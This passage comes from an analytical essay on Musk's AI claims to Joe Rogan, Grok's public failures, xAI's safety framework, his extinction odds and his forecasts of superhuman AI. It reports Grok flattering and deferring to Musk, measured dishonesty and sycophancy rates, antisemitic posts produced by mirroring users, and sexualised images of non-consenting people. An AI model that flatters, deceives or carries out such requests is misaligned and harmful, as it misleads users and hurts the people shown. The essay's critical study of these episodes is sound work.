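Grokipedia's choice of sources is a more concrete problem. The researcher Radu told DW that Grokipedia gives more weight to Reddit posts and blogs than to traditional media. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that it cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times. That is very few for nearly 900,000 articles, but an encyclopedia with competent editors would have almost none.

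A blog post titled *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* warns that the people who control how AI is trained will control the stories a society tells about itself. Musk says much the same about Google and San Francisco. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to his own company, xAI, where he promises to correct an answer overnight.

### Grok's appearances on the show

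The February 2025 episode opened with Rogan explaining that he and Musk had been trying Grok's voice features before the recording, including what he called its "sexy mode". In Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh*, he complains that they had asked for a tour of Fort Knox, where the American government stores much of its gold, but Grok kept flirting and looking for "places to sneak off to". LADbible (2025) quotes him as joking, "It's a dirty AI and it's a real problem." The two men then discussed sex robots, which Musk expected in probably less than five years.

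Listeners learned that Grok could hold a fluent spoken conversation and would say things that rival chatbots refuse to say, but they learned almost nothing about whether it told the truth. Fort Knox was a factual subject, but the character Grok was playing got in the way of the facts. The pair also tried "Unhinged Mode". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's FAQ, which described that mode's answers as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". Rudeness is easy to mistake for candour because both ignore politeness, but a rude answer can still be false.

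In October Musk suggested another party trick to Rogan, which was to point a phone's camera at a guest, ask Grok for a "vulgar roast" and keep demanding that it be more vulgar. The trick works because Grok does what its user asks, and that compliance had already caused xAI serious trouble in July.

Musk was more modest about Grok's accuracy. He said getting it to state the truth consistently had taken "an immense amount of effort" because the internet is full of nonsense. He also said xAI had made breakthroughs only recently. Rogan didn't ask him about Grok's public failures of the previous eight months.

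### Instructions, insults and flattery

Several of those failures began with Grok's *system prompt*, the written instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. An employee can change the chatbot's behavior within minutes by editing this text, without new training.

Early in 2025, Grok's answers about its owner were often candid. Morris (2025) reports in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* that in January Grok answered that Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and labor practices at his companies. In February it answered that both Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it.

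Days later, users found a new line in Grok's prompt instructing it to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan then tested Grok and got the answer that Musk does amplify disinformation.

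Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, and he was partly right. xAI had left the prompt open to inspection, so outsiders caught the instruction quickly. But one employee had been able to hide evidence from every user without a colleague's approval. This happened less than a week before Musk described Grok to Rogan as truth-seeking.

The same weakness caused a stranger failure on 14 May. People who asked Grok about things such as a baseball player's salary received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had promoted that claim, and a South African court had dismissed it as imaginary that February. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop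 employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures were sensible, but xAI should have taken them after the February incident.

In July an authorized change did more damage. Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the next few days the company added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which was close to what Musk had told Rogan in February. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organization that had defended Musk earlier that year over his gestures at Trump's inaugural events, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*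 (2025).

xAI deleted many of the posts. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that it also said it would block hate speech before Grok posted. Four days later it apologized and gave a fuller explanation. For 16 hours, outdated code had added instructions telling Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, Grok copied them. xAI removed the code and published the new prompt, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

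xAI's explanation is believable, and unusually specific for a company in trouble. It also shows how little protection the word "substantiated" gave. Grok hadn't followed evidence to an unpopular conclusion. It was trying to match the people it was talking to, and it had instructions not to mind giving offense.

Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after those posts, had a different problem. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. The independent researcher Simon Willison describes how users could watch it do this in *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* (Willison, 2025). When he asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts before it answered.

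Willison found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk, and he thought xAI probably hadn't intended the behavior. xAI agreed, and said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then told Grok in the prompt to rely on its own analysis. The episode is more worrying than a rogue edit, because Grok deferred to its owner without being told to.

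In November 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4.1, users got Grok to rate Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and rank him among the ten greatest minds in history. Many of the posts later disappeared. Musk said that people had used "adversarial prompting" to manipulate Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Some users were certainly trying to get silly answers, but several questions simply asked Grok to compare Musk with someone else. A truth-seeking AI should be able to answer that a professional athlete is fitter than a 54-year-old executive.

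### Sexualised images

Grok's most harmful episode began in late December 2025, after xAI made it easier to edit pictures on X. Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women who had not agreed to it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group isn't a neutral observer, since X sued it in 2023 and lost, and its definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear. But even a much lower count would have been very serious.

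xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers, on 9 January 2026. That reduced the number of users, but it also meant the company was charging for the feature. On 14 January it said it had blocked everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tried the tool after these changes, using photographs of themselves and colleagues and telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. It still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests.

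Governments had already begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, and said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

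That reply puts responsibility on the user, who bears some of it. But Grok made the pictures, and xAI could decide which requests Grok would carry out. The women in the photographs needed Grok to refuse, but a goal of seeking the truth gives an AI no reason to refuse, even if it knows exactly what is in a picture. The episode does fit Musk's 2018 prediction to Rogan that people would use AI against one another before it escaped their control.

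### Accuracy in tests

Grok's measured accuracy varies greatly with the task and the version. Its worst result came in March 2025, when Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 answered 94 percent of its 200 questions incorrectly, while the best tool, Perplexity, got 37 percent wrong. More than three-quarters of Grok's citations led to pages that didn't work. The test covered only finding sources, but readers need those sources to check a chatbot's claims.

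In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims circulating in the news. It asked about each of ten claims in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Grok repeated the false claim 33 percent of the time, slightly less than the average of 35 percent. Claude did so 10 percent of the time and ChatGPT 40 percent. NewsGuard asked each chatbot only 30 questions, so small differences between the scores mean little.

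Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how much a model knows separately from how often it admits it doesn't know. Its test asks 6,000 factual questions, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2025 Grok 4 answered about 40 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64 percent. So out of 100 questions it would get 40 right, get 38 wrong and decline to answer 22. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.20 a rate of about 22 percent, the lowest it had recorded for any model. That is progress on something Musk says he cares about, and it is better evidence for his claim than anything he showed Rogan.

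xAI's own figures are less flattering about candour. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it published two relevant measurements. *Dishonesty* is how often the model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe when a scenario puts it under pressure to lie. *Sycophancy* is how often it goes along with a user's mistaken view.

| Model | Dishonesty | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% |
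| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, answering at once | 46% | 23% |

xAI said that the same release made fewer factual errors than an earlier model when it answered ordinary requests for information. So Grok apparently became more accurate and more eager to please at the same time. Users got it to praise Musk's physique within days of the release, and xAI's measurements suggest that clever prompting was only part of the reason.

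### Political slant in tests

In a study by Sean Westwood and colleagues, Americans who judged chatbots' answers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. The study tested early 2025 versions, and xAI's training data presumably overlapped heavily with its rivals'. Musk had promised an alternative to "woke" AI, but ordinary users saw little difference in political slant between xAI's models and its rivals'.

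xAI then pushed Grok to the right, at least on some subjects. *The New York Times* put political questions written by the polling organization NORC to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt from May to July 2025. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The newspaper measured a change in direction, which doesn't show whether Grok ended up biased or became more balanced than before. It does show that a few sentences from xAI were enough to change the political answers millions of people received.

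Grok 4 scored 96 percent, one point behind the leader, on Anthropic's test of paired requests from the left and the right. Musk can fairly cite this result, especially because a competitor ran the test.

The Anti-Defamation League instead tested whether models recognize and argue against antisemitic and extremist ideas. It held more than 25,000 conversations with six models and published the results in January 2026. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, and Claude came first with 80. The score partly reflects what the League wants a chatbot to do, since a model can lose points for explaining an extremist argument without rebutting it. But a low score is hard to defend as truth-seeking when the claims are false, as in Holocaust denial. A model can let such claims pass even if it helps Democrats and Republicans equally well.

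### xAI's safety framework

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and released one on 20 August. It covers two main dangers. For malicious use, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, xAI set a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 to requests that Grok should refuse, and it described filters to block them. For loss of control, it chose honesty as something it could measure. Musk's theory that truthfulness makes AI safe had become company policy, in the more defensible form that people can supervise an AI only if it doesn't deceive them.

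The limit was very loose. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on the test behind the first column of figures above. The test deliberately pressures a model to deceive, so this doesn't mean Grok could lie in half of its normal conversations. But Grok 4.1 passed with a dishonesty rate of 49 percent, and the limit allowed xAI to release a model that was less honest than its predecessor. A limit that forbade any increase in dishonesty would have caught such a decline.

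Outside reviewers have rated xAI poorly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave its risk management 18 percent in July 2025, up from zero the previous autumn. Anthropic had the highest July rating, at 35 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has independent experts grade AI companies. In December 2025 they gave xAI a D, scoring it 1.17 where an A is worth 4, slightly below its July score. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its letter, so he can't easily dismiss it as hostile to him.

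Researchers at rival companies also criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called this "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published results in August, six weeks after the launch, which were useful to outsiders but came too late for anyone to object before the release.

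Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI published a new version of its framework on December 31, 2025. California can penalize a company for breaking its own commitments, so a developer that commits to little has a lower risk of being penalized.

In February 2026 a former xAI employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and that a separate department would be fake and meant to calm outsiders. He pointed to the safety of Tesla's cars and SpaceX's rockets. Wanting every engineer to take responsibility for safety is reasonable, but Tesla and SpaceX also answer to government agencies that can order a recall or ground a rocket. No such agency checked new Grok models before their release.

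## The odds of annihilation and the dates for superhuman AI

In his main discussion of AI with Rogan in 2018, Musk gave no odds of disaster and said only that superhuman AI could be terrible or great. In November 2024, he said in passing that the chance of a good outcome was about 80 percent, maybe 90, according to a paraphrase in Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223*.

Musk returned to the subject in February 2025, when Rogan asked whether AI could bring "a net benefit". Sportskeeda quotes him as saying the good outcome was "80% likely", with "Only 20% chance of annihilation". In Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*, he adds that the result will be "either super awesome or super bad" and not "something in the middle".

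The 20 percent quotation that Founderboat attributes to Musk in October 2025 is unconfirmed, because Speak's transcript contains no odds of extinction in its first two and a half hours. Founderboat also quotes him as calling flying cars "a terrible idea", but in the transcript he hints that Tesla is about to unveil one. That error makes the page poor evidence for what he said about extinction.

The odds Musk gave Rogan match those he was giving elsewhere. Days before the November episode, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). That March, he had said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that the danger was about 10 or 20 percent.

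### What the number leaves out

Musk gave Rogan no period for his 20 percent. A risk of annihilation by 2030 is much more urgent than the same risk spread over a century. If the danger is equally high every year for *n* years and adds up to 20 percent, the yearly risk is

h = 1 − 0.8^(1/n).

| Period covered by the 20 percent | Risk per year | About one chance in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.4% | 23 |
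| 10 years | 2.2% | 45 |
| 100 years | 0.22% | 450 |

An American man in his late seventies has about a 4.4 percent chance of dying in a given year. American nuclear regulators' target for serious damage to a reactor's core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Even spread over a century, Musk's figure is about 22 times that rate, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

He also changed what the number referred to. In Riyadh it was the chance that AI "goes bad", which could include a dictatorship or a long depression. He told Rogan it was the chance of "annihilation", but in the same answer he included the "woke nanny AI", which people would survive. If the good outcome has an 80 percent chance and annihilation has 20 percent, nothing is left for the nanny AI. That scenario also conflicts with his claim that nothing lies "in the middle", unless he counts oppression as "super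 bad" and uses "annihilation" loosely for every such outcome.

Musk also didn't explain how he reached the figure. His agreement with Hinton does little to explain it, because Hinton said later in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 percent and that the 10 to 20 percent figure allowed for the opinions of people he knew. The figure can still be useful, since any estimate must rest on judgment when there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But listeners can't check Musk's judgment without hearing his reasons, and he gave reasons for particular dangers without saying how much each one added to the total.

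The last omission is whether the odds assume that Musk himself succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that xAI builds the most powerful AI. Then

P(bad) = p × P(bad if xAI leads) + (1 − p) × P(bad if another company leads).

If xAI has a 50 percent chance of leading, and the risk of annihilation is 10 percent if it leads and 30 percent if a rival does, the total risk is 20 percent. In that case, xAI leading instead of a rival would cut the risk by two thirds. But the total would also be 20 percent if the risk were 20 percent whoever led, and then xAI's success would make no difference. Musk gave Rogan only the total, which isn't enough to tell whether his odds justify building AI himself.

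No later event will show that a 20 percent chance of annihilation was the right estimate and 5 percent the wrong one. Survival would be consistent with both, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare them. Musk's figure is best read as a rough statement of how worried he is.

### Two bullets in ten chambers

A few weeks after the February episode, Rogan told the comedian Andrew Schulz that Musk's odds made him nervous. Sportskeeda quotes Rogan as saying that if he were playing Russian roulette with ten chambers, "I don't like that there's two bullets in there".

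His arithmetic is right, since two in ten is 20 percent. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17 percent of the time, so the odds Musk introduces with "only" are slightly worse. With about eight billion people alive, a 20 percent chance of killing everyone equals 1.6 billion deaths on average, and Musk's lower figure of 10 percent equals 800 million. These averages don't show that either nobody dies or everyone does, and that if everyone dies, there are no later generations.

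The comparison with Russian roulette works less well in other ways. A roulette player chooses to risk his own life, whereas most of the people exposed to Musk's 20 percent risk have no say. The player can also work out his odds, which AI developers can't do. But developers may be able to reduce the risk by making their systems safer, while a player can't improve his odds once the cylinder has spun.

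The odds of survival also depend on how many times someone pulls the trigger, and Rogan described a single pull. If each new generation of AI carried its own 20 percent risk, the chance of surviving five generations would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. Musk presumably meant the total risk from all generations. If he expected ten equally dangerous generations, a total risk of 20 percent would mean a risk of about 2.2 percent for each. A company could then release several models without trouble and still have most of the danger ahead.

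Roulette also offers no prize beyond survival, whereas Musk was promising a very large one. In February 2025 he spoke of help with engineering and medicine. In October he told Rogan that only AI and robotics could save the United States from bankruptcy, since interest on the national debt already exceeded the military budget and cutting waste would only buy time. He expected plenty of demand for workers, though in different jobs, and mentioned the rooms full of people who did banks' sums by hand before electronic computers. OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement*, a machine-written summary, says he warned that desk jobs will disappear quickly. Later in the conversation with Rogan, he described a "universal high income", in which machines produce so much that anyone can have the goods and services they want. He had used the phrase with the British prime minister, Rishi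 Sunak, in 2023. Machines might well make such an income affordable, but their owners would collect the proceeds unless taxes, shared ownership or very low prices spread them around. Abundance would also leave open the question Musk raised in November 2024 of how people find meaning in life when machines do everything better.

### How worried researchers are

Musk's 20 percent is high compared with a typical AI researcher's estimate, though many researchers have given higher ones. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and they gave different groups slightly different questions:

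| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| The same, because people fail to control AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The median is the middle answer, so half the researchers in the first group said 5 percent or less. Musk's 20 percent is four times the median but close to the averages, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. Like Musk, about two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

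The people who answered the second question gave a median twice as high, even though it was narrower. This is inconsistent, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made disaster easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median estimate of people who work on AI, Musk, who mentioned his figure in passing, could easily have said 10 or 30 percent on another day.

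Professional forecasters give much lower odds than Musk does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38 percent, about one fiftieth of Musk's figure. Their records deserve some weight, but they earned them on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and neither group had practice at predicting extinction.

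These surveys show that Musk expresses a fairly alarmed view in cheerful language. They also show that most of the people he might cite in support would consider "only 20 percent" a lot, though this doesn't mean he is wrong.

### His dates so far

Musk's dates are easier to check than his odds. In February 2025 he told Rogan that AI was on course to be smarter than the smartest human by "maybe next year or a couple years", meaning 2026 to early 2027. He expected it to be smarter than all humans combined "around 2029 or 2030, probably". In October 2025 he predicted that phones would no longer have apps or operating systems in "five or six years", and that by then, or sooner, AI would produce most of what people watch and listen to.

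He has made similar forecasts for years. In 2014 he wrote that "something seriously dangerous" could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. Nothing on the scale he seemed to mean had happened by the end of 2024, though the phrase is vague enough to cover a good deal. His later forecasts are more specific:

| Made | Forecast | Due | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
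| May 2022 | AGI, which he would be surprised not to see by then | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Smarter than every human | April 2029 | Open |
| October 2024 | Able to do anything a human can | October 2026 at the latest | Three weeks left, and very unlikely |
| February 2025, to Rogan | Smarter than the smartest human | 2026 to early 2027 | Not met so far |
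| February 2025, to Rogan | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 or 2030 | Open |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

Morris (2024) reported the April 2024 forecasts in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* and noted that Musk's predictions are often premature, especially about things he is trying to sell. Musk had promised self-driving Teslas for years, originally expected to fly to Mars by 2024, and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late. Musk also had a reason to predict rapid progress in AI, because xAI was seeking investors at a valuation of up to $18 billion when he made the April forecasts and was reportedly discussing a valuation of $40 billion when he spoke in Riyadh that October.

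Salesmanship can't be the whole explanation, though. Musk made the 2020 forecast three years before he founded xAI, and he gave nearly the same date then as he did later while raising money. His dates for AI have also slipped less than his critics might expect. Between April 2024 and January 2026, his preferred date for an AI smarter than any human moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. That is a slip of 12 months over 21 months, so the predicted date was still getting closer.

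Experts have had to make larger corrections than Musk. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 their combined answer was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. Every Musk forecast of superhuman AI that has come due was too early, but the researchers' estimate moved 13 years in his direction.

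### Whether AI is smarter than the smartest human

Whether Musk's forecast is correct depends on what "smarter" means. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, but few people thought it was smarter than him. If broad knowledge is enough, the forecast was already true when Musk made it, because no person could match a leading chatbot's combined knowledge of law, medicine, Finnish grammar and programming.

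A fairer definition requires one AI system to do at least as well as the best human specialist at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including projects that take months, without a person stepping in when it fails. It doesn't require the system to handle objects or be conscious, though Musk used the phrase "silicon consciousness" when he gave Rogan the date.

The forecast for the end of 2025 clearly failed by this definition. The following January, METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, published results for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models. The model succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, whereas a good engineer can finish projects that take months.

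AI has improved a great deal since then, most of all in mathematics. In July 2025 the best score on a set of extremely hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organization, was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. Few, if any, mathematicians could produce as much across so many fields. Many of the manuscripts include computer-checked proofs, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

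There is also evidence outside mathematics, in persuasion, where many people would have expected humans to stay ahead for longer. In a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Other results count against the forecast. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7 percent under the conditions it uses to compare models. With memory tools that OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9 percent. The higher score suggests that the model has most of the necessary ability, but people can learn a new game without an engineer designing memory tools for them.

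Research is a better test of general intelligence than games, because part of the job is deciding what is worth doing. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have come out since. But OpenAI's own figures from September also show agents relying on people, who had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which the agents succeeded.

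By early October 2026, Musk's forecast to Rogan has not come true under this definition. AI has overtaken nearly everyone on tasks with clear answers that a computer can check, but it still falls short on long tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the result. Musk said "maybe", and he has until early 2027. That is little time to close the gap, but the mathematics scores went from 5 to nearly 98 percent in 14 months, so it would be unwise to predict confidently that he will be wrong again.

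### Smarter than everyone combined

The forecast for 2029 or 2030 is harder to judge because it is unclear how to add up human intelligence. Eight billion people know more than any one of them and can build things that no individual could. But a billion people who can't prove a theorem don't become able to prove it by working together. "Smarter than all humans combined" could mean that AI does more thinking in total than humanity does. It could also mean that AI can solve problems humanity couldn't solve even with everyone cooperating, which could happen much later.

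Musk usually predicts that AI will surpass all humans combined about three years after it surpasses any individual. He said so in Riyadh and to Rogan, but gave Rogan no reason for the three years. In Riyadh he said that AI would become ten times better that year. At that pace it would improve a thousandfold in three years, but going from the equivalent of one person to the equivalent of eight billion would take almost ten years.

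Three years is enough only if the AI starts as many copies. A company that started with ten million, each as capable as one person, would have the equivalent of ten billion people after a thousandfold improvement. Running that many copies is conceivable, since companies can copy software and already serve millions of users at once. But this comparison counts only the total amount of thinking. Copies of the same model tend to share its blind spots, while different people can sometimes correct one another's mistakes.

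Current forecasts give later dates than Musk's, even for much lesser achievements. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In July 2026 the estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the first general AI system was October 2032, two or three years after the date by which Musk expects AI to surpass all of humanity combined.

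The institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some people inside the industry expect faster change, although they have the same financial interest in it as Musk. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. If that happened, progress might speed up enough to make 2030 plausible, but it would still require chips, power stations and experiments, which take time to build or run however clever the designer is.

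Musk moved his predicted date slightly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when he said that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031.

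## How Musk explained building what he had warned against

Near the end of the October 2025 episode, Musk volunteered an explanation of why he ran an AI company after years of asking other people to slow down. They were discussing a future in which machines do all the work, and Rogan asked what steps would lead there and how people would find meaning in it. Musk said he didn't know how to answer the question about meaning, then turned to his own history.

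In Speak's transcript, Musk said he had called for slowing AI and avoiding "a crazy AI race" for "twenty plus years". He said he then came to see that he could be either a spectator, who "can't really influence the direction of AI", or a participant, who could try to build a truth-seeking AI that loves humanity. A few minutes later, Rogan suggested that this was one reason Musk wanted Grok to beat its rivals, and Musk said yes.

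Rude Vulture's *I've been saying for years that we need to slow down AI* reports the passage fairly, but it also quotes Musk as saying that the goal for AI should be to "simply reduce the amount of fraud". He was talking about government spending when he used those words, about 25 minutes earlier.

Musk's account simplifies his past. His well-known public warnings began in 2014, eleven years before the episode, though he may have worried privately for longer. He was also already involved in AI, having backed other people's laboratories for years before he founded xAI.

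He had told a similar story in June 2025 to young founders at an event held by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. He said he had dragged his feet on AI before accepting that it would happen with or without him, a belief that his reason for taking part depends on.

### The opposite of Google

Musk gave Rogan a fuller explanation of OpenAI in February 2025. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying, "I wanted to start something that was the opposite of Google." He thought Google wasn't paying enough attention to AI safety. Google had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI's founding and employed many of the field's best researchers.

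He has traced this worry to arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. The physicist Max Tegmark described such an argument between the two men in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk is not the only source for the story.

Musk also told Rogan that "the whole idea of creating OpenAI was mine" and that he chose its name to mean open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and use. According to Sportskeeda, he compared what happened next to giving money to protect the rainforest and then finding that somebody had cut down the trees and sold them. He called reality "an irony maximizer", in which the most ironic outcome is the most likely.

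Emails released since 2024 make the founding of OpenAI look more like a joint idea. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Musk gave Rogan the same argument for building AI in 2025, when he was suing Altman.

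His complaint about secrecy is also weaker than it sounds. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk answered "Yup". There was a safety reason for this. A company can't recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it, so carelessness at an open laboratory may have consequences that nobody can reverse, though a closed laboratory may be careless too. Musk's objection to OpenAI's secrecy and profits is therefore mainly that it broke a promise, which doesn't show that it became less safe.

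xAI went a similar way in less time. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. It dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. xAI has released some older models for anyone to download, but it keeps its best ones closed.

### Asking for restraint while building

From 2023 onwards, Musk repeatedly asked for limits on AI within weeks of expanding his own part in it:

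| Date | What he asked for | What he was building |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause on the most powerful models | Incorporated xAI |
| November 2023 | An independent referee to watch AI companies | xAI released the first version of Grok |
| August and September 2024 | A California safety law | xAI's data center in Memphis |
| July to September 2026 | Companies reviewing each other's models; a more careful pace | SpaceX was renting computers to a rival and buying a coding company |

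He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory stopped.

The timing looks bad for Musk because he would have given up almost nothing during the pause. xAI had no model, let alone one better than GPT-4. A six-month pause would have stopped OpenAI from moving ahead and left xAI free to hire staff, buy chips and train smaller models. The letter's signatories included researchers with no company to protect, so the timing doesn't make the letter a trick, but Musk's signature is poor evidence of how much he would give up for safety.

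The Chinook Observer notes that Musk appeared at the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, the day after his conversation with Rogan came out. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, he told reporters he hoped for a "third-party referee" who could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm. This was the "insight committee" he had described to Rogan in 2018. By the end of that week, xAI had given Grok to its first users.

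His support for California's bill SB 1047 is better evidence that he meant it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk wrote on 26 August 2024 that it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass it. The legislature passed it within days, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

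Unlike the pause, SB 1047 would have restrained xAI. It covered any developer doing business in California, and xAI was about to train models on the scale the bill addressed. The fixed cost of audits usually hurts smaller companies more, which weakens the cynical argument that a new company with little to lose gains when regulators inspect its larger competitors.

His companies have since become more selective about which AI rules they support. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. That December it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. These choices are consistent with Musk wanting rules against catastrophe and disliking most others, but they also protect xAI's trade secrets.

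Meanwhile, xAI grew quickly. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. Its first Memphis data center, Colossus, started up with 100,000 Nvidia chips after 122 days of work, according to the company, which Semafor called "astonishingly record time". xAI ran the site partly on dozens of gas turbines. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that civil rights groups protested because the turbines worsened air pollution in a mostly Black neighborhood. Here Musk prioritized avoiding delay, with some harm to people living nearby.

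### The lawsuit against OpenAI

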